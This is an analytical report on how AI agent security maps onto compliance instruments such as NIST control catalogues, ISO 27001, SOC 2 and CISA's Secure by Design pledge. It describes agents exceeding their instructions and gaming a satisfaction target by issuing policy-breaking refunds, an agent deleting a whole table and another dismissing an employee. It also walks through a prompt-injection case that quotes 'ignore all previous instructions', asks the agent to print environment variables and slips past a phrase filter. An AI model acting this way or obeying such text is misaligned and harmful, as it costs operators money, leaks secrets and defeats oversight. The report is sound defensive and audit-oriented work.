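# Fitting AI agent security into secure-by-design and compliance regimes

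## AI agents, security controls and how compliance is checked

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human supervision. For example, an agent can issue a refund by reading the customer's message, calculating the amount and writing it to a payment database, whereas a chatbot can only answer questions about the refund. Companies use agents for customer support, programming, purchasing and other tasks, and their customers and regulators want evidence that the agents will not do damage.

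Many of the companies that build agents respond to that demand in the terms of computer security. This is convenient because ordinary software already has pledges, catalogues of safeguards, certificates, audit reports and laws, as well as people whose job is to check them. But most of these instruments are older than agents. How well they fit depends on what a firm must prove under each one and on what has gone wrong with the agent, so we begin with one agent and two failures.

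### The injected refund

Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, describe a customer-support agent that they built at Google and released as open-source code. The agent normally reads a customer's request, writes a short Python program to calculate the refund after any restocking deduction, records the approved refund in the database and sends a receipt. Because the model decides which steps to take from instructions in ordinary language, and writes the program during each run, the company cannot review the agent's behaviour line by line in advance, as it could with a conventional refund form.

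The model receives the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and the contents of any document the agent opens all as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. White text on a white background in an attached invoice might be enough.

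In Google's demonstration from August 17, 2026, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and pay $10,000 because the order arrived damaged. The same message asks the agent to run a script that prints the server's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. Security specialists call an attack typed openly to the agent direct prompt injection, and one delivered through a document or web page indirect prompt injection. Both exploit the same weakness in the model. An agent with a shared database connection and no isolation for its code could pay the money and leak the keys in response to this one message. This report calls that failure the injected refund.

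Saboo and Dong put their safeguards outside the model rather than in the system prompt. They reject prompt instructions such as "never refund more than the order total" because an attacker can get the model to break them, and because their effect can change when someone edits the prompt or updates the model. Instead, the agent signs every change to the database with its own cryptographic key, so each refund can be traced to the agent that made it. The code it writes runs in a sealed environment with no network connection and a five-second time limit. A gateway, which is conventional software between the model and the systems it touches, checks messages and database commands against fixed rules. Each of these is a security control, meaning a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check.

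Google's sample code also shows that some security controls are much better than others. One part of the gateway searches incoming messages for suspicious phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "10,000.00". The attacker in the example writes "ignore all previous instructions" and "$10,000", neither of which matches anything on the printed list. A later rule would stop the payment by blocking any update to the orders table that lacks the figure 149.00. The rule is crude (a refund of $1,149.00 would pass, since it contains the same digits) and is only there for the demonstration. But it checks the payment amount, which an assessor can test far more easily than a model's resistance to persuasion.

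Least privilege, another security control, means giving a user or program only the access its task needs. A refund agent needs to write refunds to the orders table, but it does not need to read the payroll or raise its own spending limit. Least privilege reduces the damage from an injected refund however the attacker words the message. It cannot eliminate that damage, because the agent must still be able to pay refunds.

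### The overgenerous refund

The agent's remaining power can cause a failure even without an attacker. In a hypothetical case, the overgenerous refund, a retailer tells the same agent to raise customer satisfaction scores. Its written policy allows refunds only within 30 days of delivery, only on returned goods, and less a restocking charge. However, the technical controls let the agent refund up to the order total without human approval. Customers who get refunds give high scores, so the agent begins to give full refunds 45 days after delivery, and later it stops asking for the goods back. The retailer loses money for weeks on refunds that break its policy, although every customer asks honestly and every payment stays within the authorised limit.

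Researchers call this pattern specification gaming, which means achieving the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. It also falls under Google Cloud's term "rogue agent actions", which covers misbehaviour with or without an attacker. Since 2026, US agencies have had their own term, "control incident", for significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures.

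Something close to the hypothetical case of the overgenerous refund seems to have happened already. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, relayed an account by Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, of a customer-service agent that decided on its own to approve refunds that broke policy. According to Todd's blog post *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking*, which draws on a CNBC report, a customer left a good review after getting a refund, and the agent kept granting refunds to collect more good reviews for weeks before anyone noticed. These details are second-hand. In some versions, a customer talked the agent into the first refund. The hypothetical case is a cleaner test because it doesn't involve even this kind of manipulator.

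Luitel (2026) gives a smaller example, also hypothetical, in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. When the user disputes the charge, the retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, and the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy. The records are in order, but they don't undo the purchase.

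### Security, safety and what the standards protect

Security here means protection against an adversary, and safety means protection against harm from any cause. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use "safety" only for unintended harm, though they acknowledge a broader usage, as in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which counts malicious use as a safety matter too. They explain the difference with a message sent over a network. If noise corrupts the message, a checksum (a short number computed from the text) will reveal the error. An intruder who alters the message can compute a new checksum, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. The tools differ because an adversary, unlike noise, adapts. Security failures can cause safety failures, as when a hijacked car crashes. The reverse also happens, since a model that is too trusting, which Lin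 and colleagues class as a safety flaw, is easier to hijack. The agent in the overgenerous refund is not much like either the noise or the intruder, because it has no malice but does search for whatever works.

Security standards traditionally protect three properties of information and systems: confidentiality (only the right people can read the information), integrity (nobody alters it improperly) and availability (it is there when people need it). The injected refund damages two of them, since the leaked keys breach confidentiality and the $10,000 entry breaches the integrity of the ledger. The overgenerous refund is harder to classify, because nobody read anything they should not have, the ledger accurately records payments by an authorised agent, and the system kept running. It could be called an integrity failure on the grounds that a refund against policy is an improper change to the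 ledger, but "improper" would then cover poor business decisions by a party with permission to make them, which is probably a broader meaning than most security teams would accept.

The choice of properties matters because standards bodies are applying the same properties to agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to produce versions of that catalogue, called overlays, each tailored to one kind of system. Overlays are planned for single agents and for groups of agents, and NIST describes their focus as the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users.

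The project's title uses "Super Intelligence" (SI) because an executive order of September 29, 2026 requires US agencies to write that term instead of AI. This text uses AI. The order covers the same systems as before. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that it adopts the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence and that some agencies' web pages still mix the two terms. NIST renamed its project on October 20 but did not change its earlier documents, so the same work appears under both names.

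### What each kind of instrument makes a firm prove

Compliance instruments differ in who does the checking and in whether the product or the company behind it is checked. For agents, the second difference matters at least as much as the first.

A voluntary pledge requires the least proof. One example is the Secure by Design pledge, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs for software makers. It is named after the principle that the maker, not the customer, is responsible for building security into a product and switching it on by default. Firms that sign promise to work towards listed goals and to show their progress publicly, but no assessor checks their work. If the maker of the refund agent signed and then did little, it would risk only embarrassment.

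An organisation using a control catalogue such as NIST's selects the controls that suit its system and documents how it meets each one. An assessor then examines the documents, interviews staff and tests the controls. For the refund agent, that could mean reading the list of its database permissions, asking who approved them, and attempting a payment above the cap with the agent's own credentials. The resulting evidence applies only to that system, and its value depends on how well the organisation selected the controls. US federal agencies must use the catalogue for their own systems, while private firms mostly use it by choice or because a contract requires it.

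ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, is a management system standard, so a certificate covers how an organisation manages risk, not how a product behaves. An outside certification body checks that the firm identifies its risks, gives each an owner, chooses security controls, reviews the results and corrects what fails. The firm may also accept a risk, provided it does so knowingly and keeps a record. A retailer could therefore hold a valid certificate while its refund agent misbehaved, as long as the process around the agent was in order.

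The common auditor's report for customers in the United States is the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on the security controls a company has described. In the more demanding version, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months, usually by sampling. If the company states that a manager approves every refund above $500, the auditor might check a few dozen such refunds for the approvals. The auditor would not check refunds below $500, because the company made no statement about them.

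The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act impose mandatory duties on firms, and authorities can impose fines or keep a product off the market. The United States has no equivalent federal statute for agents, but its general criminal law applies to companies that use them, and on December 3, 2026 the Justice Department explained how prosecutors will judge such companies' compliance programmes. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), firms should be ready to explain what their AI has authority to do, what tools they use to track and reduce risks, and how managers learn of incidents and respond. The guidance creates no new legal duties. Unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself make a company criminally liable, and prosecutors may give credit for a serious programme even if it failed to prevent misconduct.

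The guidance also warns firms that technical permissions and an instruction to the AI to obey the law do not on their own show that a programme is effective. The same reasoning applies to the overgenerous refund, although prosecutors would have little interest in that case because a retailer commits no crime by giving away its own money. The agent had correct permissions and a written policy, and neither prevented the refund. In the announcement from the Department of Justice (2026), Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs its AI task force, urged companies to "scope agent authority", monitor effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Scoping authority means applying least privilege. Monitoring could catch an overgenerous refund, but only if it is set up to detect departures from policy as well as intruders.

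### Mapping

Most of these instruments are older than agents, so firms apply them by mapping, which means matching a risk or safeguard for agents to an entry in an existing framework. For example, a compliance officer at the retailer might record the risk that the agent could pay out any amount, match it to the Least Privilege entry in NIST's catalogue, and cite the agent's spending cap as evidence. ISO/IEC 27001 and the SOC 2 criteria also cover access, so the same cap and the same printout of its settings can serve as evidence for all three.

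Firms have practical reasons to cover AI agents with their existing security controls. They already employ people who know the control catalogue, and their security budgets pay for audits, whereas they would have to justify a separate budget for agent safety to the finance department. Their auditors have a routine for testing access limits but probably none for testing whether an agent respects the purpose of a refund policy. Large buyers also send suppliers security questionnaires about certificates, audit reports and access rules before they sign. A supplier that can fit its agent into its existing answers gets through purchasing faster than one that has to explain a new kind of risk.

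There is also a good technical case for mapping, because much of what goes wrong with agents comes from well-known security faults. The injected refund does its worst damage through a shared database connection and code that runs without isolation, which a competent auditor would have flagged before anyone added a language model. Google's *Showcase of building a secure agent*, a training exercise for developers, lists least privilege among the familiar measures that remain essential. It also calls for specialised guardrails that check what passes to and from the AI in real time.

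The match itself is a judgement, usually the firm's own, and an entry that suits human staff or conventional programs may only partly suit an agent. Google's safeguards would do little about an overgenerous refund. The agent signs the payment with its valid key, the sealed environment runs the arithmetic without incident, and the gateway allows a $149 refund on a $149 order. (One of Saboo and Dong's automated tests checks that a $149 refund goes through.) An assessor could still tick every mapped entry. The retailer could add a rule for the 30-day window, which a gateway can check as easily as the amount. A rule for whether a customer's story about a damaged parcel is believable would be harder to write, and judgements of that kind are a large part of the reason for using an agent.

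## How Google and Microsoft describe agent safety as security

The safeguards around Saboo and Dong's refund agent follow a general pattern that Google had already published. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) names two main risks, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and calls for a specialised field of "Agent Security". The abstract describes the work as an "aspirational framework". It sets out what Google is working towards, and nobody could certify a product against it.

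### Rogue actions with no attacker

Díaz and colleagues define rogue actions as "unintended, harmful, or policy-violating agent behaviors" and call them a primary security risk. The first cause they give is prompt injection, but they add that rogue actions can also happen without malicious input, when the agent misunderstands what someone wants. In their example, a user tells an agent to "email Mike about the project update", and the agent picks the wrong Mike and sends him sensitive information. They also mention an agent that misreads the buttons on a complicated website and buys something by accident.

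The email to the wrong Mike is easy to accept as a security failure because it gave confidential information to someone who shouldn't have it, and security teams have dealt with misdirected email for decades. The accidental purchase fits less well with confidentiality, integrity and availability. Under Google's definition, breaking a written policy is enough, whether or not it affects any of those three properties, so the overgenerous refund counts as a security risk.

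Google's *Focus on Agents*, a guide within its Secure AI Framework, has since made this explicit. It divides rogue actions into malicious and accidental ones, and notes that the accidental kind is "sometimes known as misalignment". Safety researchers use that word for AI systems that pursue something other than what people want, and the guide includes it in a list of security risks. The same grouping has spread to the wider industry. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes both Google and Microsoft. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) lists both prompt injection and errors that compound over a long task as reasons an agent may act outside its intended scope.

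Díaz and colleagues point out that the possible damage from a rogue action grows with the agent's permissions and tools, whatever caused the action. Least privilege therefore limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks, which is a reasonable argument for treating agent safety as security. It doesn't limit the harm that an agent does with the permissions it needs for its job.

### Three principles

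Díaz and colleagues propose three principles for agent developers. Each leads to controls that companies already use for staff and ordinary software. The last column below applies them to the refund agent.

| Principle | Familiar security control | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Agents have well-defined human controllers | A separate identity for each agent, and consent for critical actions | The agent has its own account, a named employee answers for it, and large refunds wait for approval |
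| Agents have limited powers | Authentication (proving who is acting) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) | The permission list matches the job, and a payment above the cap fails |
| Agents' actions and planning are observable | Secure, central logging | An assessor can trace a sample of refunds back to the customer's message and the agent's database command |

The match is close but not exact. The first principle requires a system to reliably tell its controller's instructions apart from everything else it reads. Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", objects in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* that nobody knows how to do this. He notes that Google concedes the point when it writes that current models "do not provide rigorous separation" between the parts of a prompt. An assessor would therefore have to record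 the requirement as unmet for any agent that reads messages from strangers.

Díaz and colleagues want to go beyond ordinary least privilege by making an agent's permissions change with the task. A general-purpose assistant, for example, would lose the power to delete files while it is helping with creative writing. Willison finds this intriguing but can only imagine doing it with more AI, which would have to guess the task and could be misled by an attacker. Shifting permissions would also make an assessor's job harder, because a printed list would only describe them at one moment. The refund agent has a single job, so a fixed list would probably be enough.

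The logs should cover the agent's inputs, the tools it used and what it passed to them, its outputs and, ideally, its intermediate reasoning. A retailer with such logs would have a record of every overgenerous refund, including the ones 45 days after delivery, but someone would still have to compare the record with the refund policy.

In a Japanese-language post, *AI の最前線を守るために*, Google also says the security capabilities that apply the three principles ensure that its agents are secure by design.

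### The policy engine

Google's most concrete proposal is a policy engine that checks each of an agent's actions before it happens. It is a fuller version of Saboo and Dong's gateway. Díaz and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that makes purchases.

When the model decides to buy something, it issues a request that includes the price. The policy engine intercepts the request and compares it with fixed rules. These rules can depend on whether the action involves money, whether it is reversible, and whether the agent has recently read untrusted material. The engine then allows the action, blocks it, or asks the user to confirm it. Under the paper's spending rule, it blocks purchases over $500, asks for confirmation between $100 and $500, and allows smaller purchases.

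An assessor can audit this rule because it always gives the same result for the same request, whatever text has influenced the model. She can submit purchases of $99, $101, $499 and $501, knowing in advance what should happen to each. She can also read the rule, find out who approved it and when it was last changed, and compare it with the logs. The test results still hold if the company replaces the model halfway through the audit period, though they don't show that $500 was a sensible limit.

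Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with many tools needs a very large number of rules, and that a simple rule cannot take account of context. For example, an agent that sends an email after reading a document may be doing what the user asked, or it may be leaking the document to an attacker.

### The two refunds under the spending rule

If the retailer applies the same limits to refunds, the policy engine blocks the injected request for a $10,000 refund. The spending rule doesn't protect the access keys, however, because printing them costs no money. Protecting them requires a separate rule on what code the agent may run, or the sealed environment that Saboo and Dong use.

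An attacker who asks for a $450 refund would trigger a request for confirmation, which the retailer needs to send to an employee. Díaz and colleagues have the user confirm, which makes sense when an agent is spending the user's own money. But a customer-service agent's user is the customer, who in this case is the attacker and would approve the refund. A fraudulent refund of $99 would not trigger a request, so the retailer would also want to limit the total it refunds to any one customer.

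In the overgenerous refund, a customer honestly asks for $149 back 45 days after delivery. An employee now has to approve the payment. If her screen shows only the order number and the amount, the request looks normal and she will probably approve it. If it also shows the delivery date and that the goods haven't been returned, she has reason to refuse, and the retailer may discover the problem on the first day instead of weeks later. But on an $80 order, the agent could keep breaking the policy without anyone seeing an approval request.

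The retailer could put more of its policy into the engine by requiring a warehouse scan of the returned goods before any refund, in addition to the 30-day window. That would stop the overgenerous refund as described, using a security control that an assessor can test. But the agent could no longer make the exceptions a sensible employee would, such as for a customer whose parcel arrived smashed.

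### Defences that depend on a model

Google Cloud writes that securing agents "demands a new security paradigm", and Díaz and colleagues supplement fixed rules with a layer of defences that use AI models to assess what the rules cannot. Developers can train the agent's model on examples of attacks so that it learns to ignore them, use a smaller guard model to scan inputs and outputs for signs of an attack, and have a model estimate how likely the agent's plan is to end badly.

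None of these defences is guaranteed to work, because models can fail unpredictably and a new kind of attack may fool the guard as well as the agent. Díaz and colleagues therefore consider them inadequate on their own for critical or irreversible actions. Willison struggles to see why they are worth adding at all. Google argues that they make attacks harder and more expensive, and can recognise patterns that fixed rules miss. That seems fair as long as nobody treats them as a hard limit.

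This layer matters more for the overgenerous refund than for the injected one, because a model or a person has to judge whether a customer's story is believable. But training on attacks and scanning for attacks would both miss an honest request, so only the check on the agent's plan has much chance of helping. Google Cloud now offers something like this check. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, a "semantic policy engine" in its agent platform compares an agent's proposed actions with the user's intent and with rules written in plain language. A retailer could presumably add the rule "refund only returned goods", but such a rule needs interpretation, so an assessor could not test it as conclusively as a $500 limit.

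In *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI*, another Google paper, Grzelak, Olive and Pande explain why AI complicates security assurance, the work of checking that safeguards do what their designers intended. They write that a few tests with the same good result give less assurance for AI than they might for ordinary code. A model can respond differently to the same prompt, and a sample of harmless inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on an input that an attacker has designed.

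Suppose an agent mishandles one request in a hundred, at random. An auditor who tries 30 requests has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure (0.99 to the power of 30). She would need around 300 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. Even then, the result would only apply to requests like the ones she tried, and an attacker would look for different ones.

Grzelak and colleagues recommend more testing by red teams, specialists who attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. They also suggest putting a filter with fixed rules around the model, because engineers can test the filter separately and with much more confidence. This is sound advice, but the strongest evidence it produces will tend to be about what a fixed rule can express.

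The emphasis on attackers is also visible in Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, a questionnaire for security staff. It defines rogue actions as accidental or malicious, and one question asks about guardrails against accidental misuse. But the only question about testing is whether the company has tried prompt injection attacks on its agent. A retailer could truthfully answer yes to all seven questions while its agent was giving away full refunds. (Google offers the questionnaire as a way to start conversations, not as an audit.)

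### Shostack's criticism

A month after the Díaz paper's release, Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling (working out in advance what could go wrong with a system), reviewed it in *Google's approach to AI Agents* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He found it useful because developers can start from its general list of threats and add their own, and buyers can use it to decide whether Google's product meets their needs. He thinks using the paper this way works better for buyers than most formal programmes for checking suppliers. He also made three complaints.

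He responded sarcastically to the principle that agent powers must have limitations: "Really? Thank you so much!" But he admitted it was worth stating, because nobody seemed to have stated it for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Google also goes beyond the general principle, requiring that agents cannot raise their own privileges and that users can inspect and withdraw the powers they gave them. The spending rule is an example of such a limit in practice.

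Shostack's more serious complaint was that the paper doesn't make clear who has to do what. He thought most of the testing it describes was work for Google's customers, though the text doesn't say so. The paper addresses its principles to "agentic product developers", which only partly clarifies this. *Focus on Agents* is clearer. It assigns user approval, permissions and logging to "model consumers", the firms that build products on a model. A retailer that builds its refund agent on Google's model would therefore be responsible for all three. This answers Shostack's complaint, though a retailer may have expected the model's maker to be responsible for security.

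Shostack also asked whose interests an agent should be aligned with. Díaz and colleagues define alignment as a reasonable match with the user's intent, but Google DeepMind has elsewhere referred to society's goals and to the developer's intent. He asked whom the agent serves if the travel site Expedia uses Google's model to buy someone a ticket.

The refund agent has the same problem. The customer wants a refund, and the retailer wants both high satisfaction scores and compliance with its policy. The overgenerous refund pleases the customer and raises the scores, so by some definitions the agent is perfectly aligned. Google's paper partly answers this by requiring a defined set of human controllers, so the retailer must declare that its staff, not its customers, control the agent. The paper leaves open what the agent should do when the staff have given it two conflicting aims, and lists "conflicting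 goals" among the questions for developers to consider.

### Microsoft's safety and security columns

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team published *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, which lists 27 ways agents can fail. Unlike Google, Microsoft sorts them into 16 security failures and 11 safety failures. Security failures cause a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Safety failures affect "the responsible implementation of AI" and typically harm users or society. Microsoft drew the list from attacks on its own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers.

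Several of the safety entries involve no attacker. In one, an agent adding records to a database runs low on storage and deletes all the old records to make room. This is similar to the overgenerous refund, because the agent achieves its objective by sacrificing something its owner obviously cared about. In another entry, a user looking at a single record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

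These seem to be security failures by Microsoft's own definition, since the owner has lost data that should have been there. The security column includes "excessive agency", which also needs no attacker. For example, a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee, and the agent, which has access to every function of the personnel system, dismisses the employee. My best guess is that Microsoft put this under security because tighter permissions would have prevented the dismissal, though there may be no underlying logic.

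On that reading, a reviewer could put the overgenerous refund in either column, calling it a safety failure if they blamed the satisfaction target or excessive agency if they blamed the agent's loose limits. The two columns lead to different checks. Outside auditors already test for confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the safety column takes its scope from Microsoft's own Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company re-engineered that standard during the year and supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. A retailer's auditor could not repeat those reviews.

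### A year of red-team findings

In June 2026, after twelve months of red-team work on agents in actual use, Microsoft revised the list. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* adds seven failure modes:

- tampering with the tools and instructions that an agent takes from outside suppliers
- redirecting an agent's goal while it appears to be doing its task
- agents that trust other agents' false claims of authority
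- misleading content on the screens that an agent reads
- gradual contamination of a long session
- abuse of MCP and similar connections to tools, for which researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in 2025
- agents that reveal how they work inside

All seven involve attackers or information that helps them. Even goal hijacking, which sounds as if it would include the overgenerous refund, covers only goals that an adversary has redirected. This is expected, because a red team spends its time attacking. A year of its work produces a good record of what attackers can do and very little about what agents do when nobody attacks them, so the absence of new failures without an attacker is not evidence that such failures are rare.

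Red teamers defeated human approval more reliably than any other safeguard. Sometimes people approved things they should have refused, or the system never asked them. In several tests, an attack led to serious harm with no human involvement after someone started the agent. Bryan and colleagues had warned in 2025 that people grow tired and approve requests when they receive too many. Willison expects the same when a system asks people to confirm everything, and he likes Google's policy engine because it asks only about the riskier actions.

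Even so, the red-team finding mainly weakens Google's spending rule for amounts between $100 and $500, where the rule relies on a person paying attention. Amounts above $500 are blocked automatically, so the findings about approval give no reason to doubt that part of the rule. A retailer concerned about these findings might lower the $500 threshold and send its staff fewer, more informative approval requests.

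Microsoft recommends auditing the approval process as a security control. Fixed rules should determine when approval is required. Each request should describe what the agent's tools are about to do, without relying on the agent's own summary. Actions that are hard to reverse should need stronger approval, and an unusual rise in requests should trigger an alert. An assessor who followed this advice would examine the approval screen as well as the approval log. A log of a thousand approvals, each given within two seconds, shows that the company has an approval step but suggests that it isn't working.

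These improvements would also help when there is no attacker. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that asks a user for permission to send an email but doesn't say who will receive it or what it contains. They class this as a safety failure, and an attacker's manipulation of the approval step as a security failure. A more informative approval screen would help with both, and it would show the retailer's employee that the goods had never been returned.

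### "Not a compliance checklist"

Microsoft tells developers that the revised taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". They should ask whether each failure mode can happen in their system, under what conditions, and whether they have a safeguard that would detect or prevent it.

The distinction is useful because a firm can tick "human approval" on a checklist once its agent has an approval button, but to answer Microsoft's questions it has to work out who presses the button, what that person sees and what happens when forty requests arrive in an hour. The answers will differ between systems, so a customer would learn little from a list of 27 or 34 ticks.

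But Microsoft also encourages teams to use the taxonomy as a checklist. In the same post it calls the seven new categories "mandatory coverage areas" for red teams and gives four actions to complete within the quarter. It also offered the original taxonomy as an overview of how agents fail to governance and risk staff, who often work by matching one list against another. Microsoft's questions resemble those a company must answer in a formal risk assessment, so a careful compliance team could use the taxonomy well. The greater danger is that a team treats the list as complete. Bryan and colleagues state that it isn't, and a retailer that worked only through the seven additions would miss a failure like the overgenerous refund.

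By October 2026 Microsoft was using a comparison that suits that failure better. In *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, Abdo (2026) presents agents as insiders, the security term for people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems. Fadilpašić (2026) reported on the related products in *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*. Companies that plan for insider threats already accept that an authorised account can do harm, which is how the retailer loses money. However, they usually look for signs such as large downloads or logins at odd hours. The refund agent would show neither, because it is handling real orders for satisfied customers.

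## CISA's Secure by Design pledge applied to an agent

Google calls its agents secure by design, and it has also signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge. CISA launched the pledge in May 2024 with 68 software makers, and GovCIO Media's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge* lists both Google and Microsoft among them.

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* covers enterprise software, both installed and cloud-based. Signatories promise a good-faith effort towards seven goals over the following year. Companies that make measurable progress should publish an account of it within that year, while those that don't are only encouraged to tell CISA what they tried. The pledge is not legally binding, and CISA neither enforces it nor verifies what companies report.

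When the pledge launched, ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA's cyber resilience program* noted that it was unclear whether signatories could pick and choose among the goals. The pledge commits them to work towards all seven, but lets them start with some products and publish a roadmap for the rest. A company that sells both a database and an agent could report on the database this year and leave the agent for later.

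### The pledge in 2026

CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies in September 2025. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026), from Bright Defense, which sells security reviews of suppliers, put the number at 367 in July 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the 2025 list, so a signatory's agent may well run on a model from a company that had not signed the pledge.

CISA had lost roughly a third of its staff, CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* reported in February 2026. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, told the publication that secure-by-design was one of the two areas with the biggest losses. According to a letter published in August by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026), CISA intends to hire more than 300 people, but the administration's budget proposal would eliminate nearly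 900 more posts. Geller (2026), in *Trump's CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities*, reports that Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, gave senators only high-level answers about rebuilding the agency.

The two people who led the initiative have left and started a nonprofit, which they announced on November 9 in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026).

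Progress reports are less evident than new signatures. In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to reports from ten companies, including Microsoft but not Google. It omitted the security company Sophos, which had also published its progress. The newest report mentioned in Bright Defense's 2026 review is from July 2025, though companies may still be reporting on their own websites. The pledge has no inspectors, so it depends on CISA staff or customers to notice when a company stops reporting.

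### Multi-factor authentication and default passwords

Suppose a software company sells the refund agent to the retailer as a cloud service and signs the pledge. The first goal is wider use of multi-factor authentication, which requires something more than a password to log in, such as a code on a phone. This applies directly to the retailer's employees, especially those who can raise the agent's spending cap or approve large refunds. The agent proves its identity with a cryptographic key instead, so the company would have to reinterpret the goal for it, perhaps by issuing keys that expire after an hour. CISA also suggests publishing separate adoption figures for standard users and administrators, but the agent doesn't fit either category.

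The second goal is to get rid of default passwords, which CISA defines as passwords shared by every copy of a product. This applies directly to agents, since each retailer's agent should have its own credentials for the database. But the definition doesn't cover tools that require no password at all, which is worse. Agents often reach their tools through MCP, where authentication was optional until March 2025, according to *MCP Poses Security Risks*. The maker of a tool without authentication could truthfully report that it had met the goal, because the tool has no default password.

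Neither goal would prevent either refund, because the agent is properly logged in throughout. The pledge also has no goal for limiting what an account can do after login, so a maker could work towards all seven goals and still sell an agent with no spending cap.

### Prompt injection as a class of vulnerability

The third goal is to reduce an entire class of vulnerability across a company's products. One of CISA's examples is SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a form and the program runs it. The standard fix is the parametrised query. The program sends the database a fixed command with blanks and sends the user's text separately, so the database treats that text only as content for the blanks. A company that does this everywhere has removed SQL injection from its products, and a reviewer can check by searching the code for commands built any other way.

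Prompt injection has no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection, because a model has no separate place for the customer's text. Zabierek and Lord base their case for secure design on defects the industry has "understood for decades" and could have prevented, a description that fits SQL injection well but not prompt injection.

The pledge's wording is looser than its examples. It requires a maker to work on reducing a class of vulnerability, not to eliminate it, and CISA recommends building blocks that make a class "impossible (or significantly more difficult)" to introduce. A maker could therefore choose prompt injection, but because signatories pick the class themselves, it could also choose SQL injection and never mention prompts.

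A maker that did choose prompt injection could measure progress by reporting how often attacks succeed in its own tests. If the success rate fell from 20% to 2% in a year, that would be a real improvement, but an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98^50).

A better measure would be how much a successful injection can do. The maker could list every action its agent can take after reading a stranger's message and count those that no fixed rule checks. A reviewer could then confirm from the settings that the count had fallen, say from nine to two. Lowering the count reduces the consequences of prompt injection but doesn't fix the weakness itself. This still seems a fair reading of the goal, provided the maker says which of the two it has reduced.

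The third goal applies much more directly to the conventional software around the model. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* describes how Arve Kjoelen, a former head of security at McAfee, analyzed the 99 vulnerabilities published for MCP software in 2025. Roughly 60% came from command injection, a flaw developers know how to prevent, in which a program passes outside text to the operating system as a command.

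The maker of the refund agent could stop the model from writing database commands and let it fill in only an order number and an amount. An injected message could then no longer make the agent delete a table or read the payroll through that connection. It could still make the agent enter $10,000 as the amount, so the agent would also need a spending cap.

Vulnerabilities in this software are hard to count. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traces ten public vulnerability records, in separate products, to a single design choice in MCP. Automated scans can also mislead. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser examined more than 19,000 open-source MCP servers for Trend Micro, a signatory, and found that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI had identified were exploitable. A maker that published raw scan counts from before and after a clean-up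 would mostly be reporting false alarms.

### Patches and outside testers

The fourth goal is to make security patches easier to install, and for cloud products CISA wants the maker to apply them. This goal applies directly to the agent's ordinary code but needs reinterpreting for the model, because a new version that resists one attack may also handle honest refund requests differently. CISA encourages automatic updates by default where appropriate. For a model, an automatic update should probably include repeating the refund tests before the switch and giving the retailer a way to return to the previous version.

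If the retailer's own satisfaction target caused the overgenerous refund, no patch from the maker would fix the problem. The retailer would have to change the target or add the rules it left out.

The fifth goal is a vulnerability disclosure policy. The maker authorises members of the public to test its products, gives them a channel for reports, promises not to sue those who follow the policy in good faith, and allows them to publish what they find. In July 2026, CISA and agencies from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands issued further guidance on running vulnerability disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

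The goal applies directly to agents, but a researcher whose attack on a live refund agent succeeds takes the retailer's money. The maker should therefore provide a test copy with invented orders.

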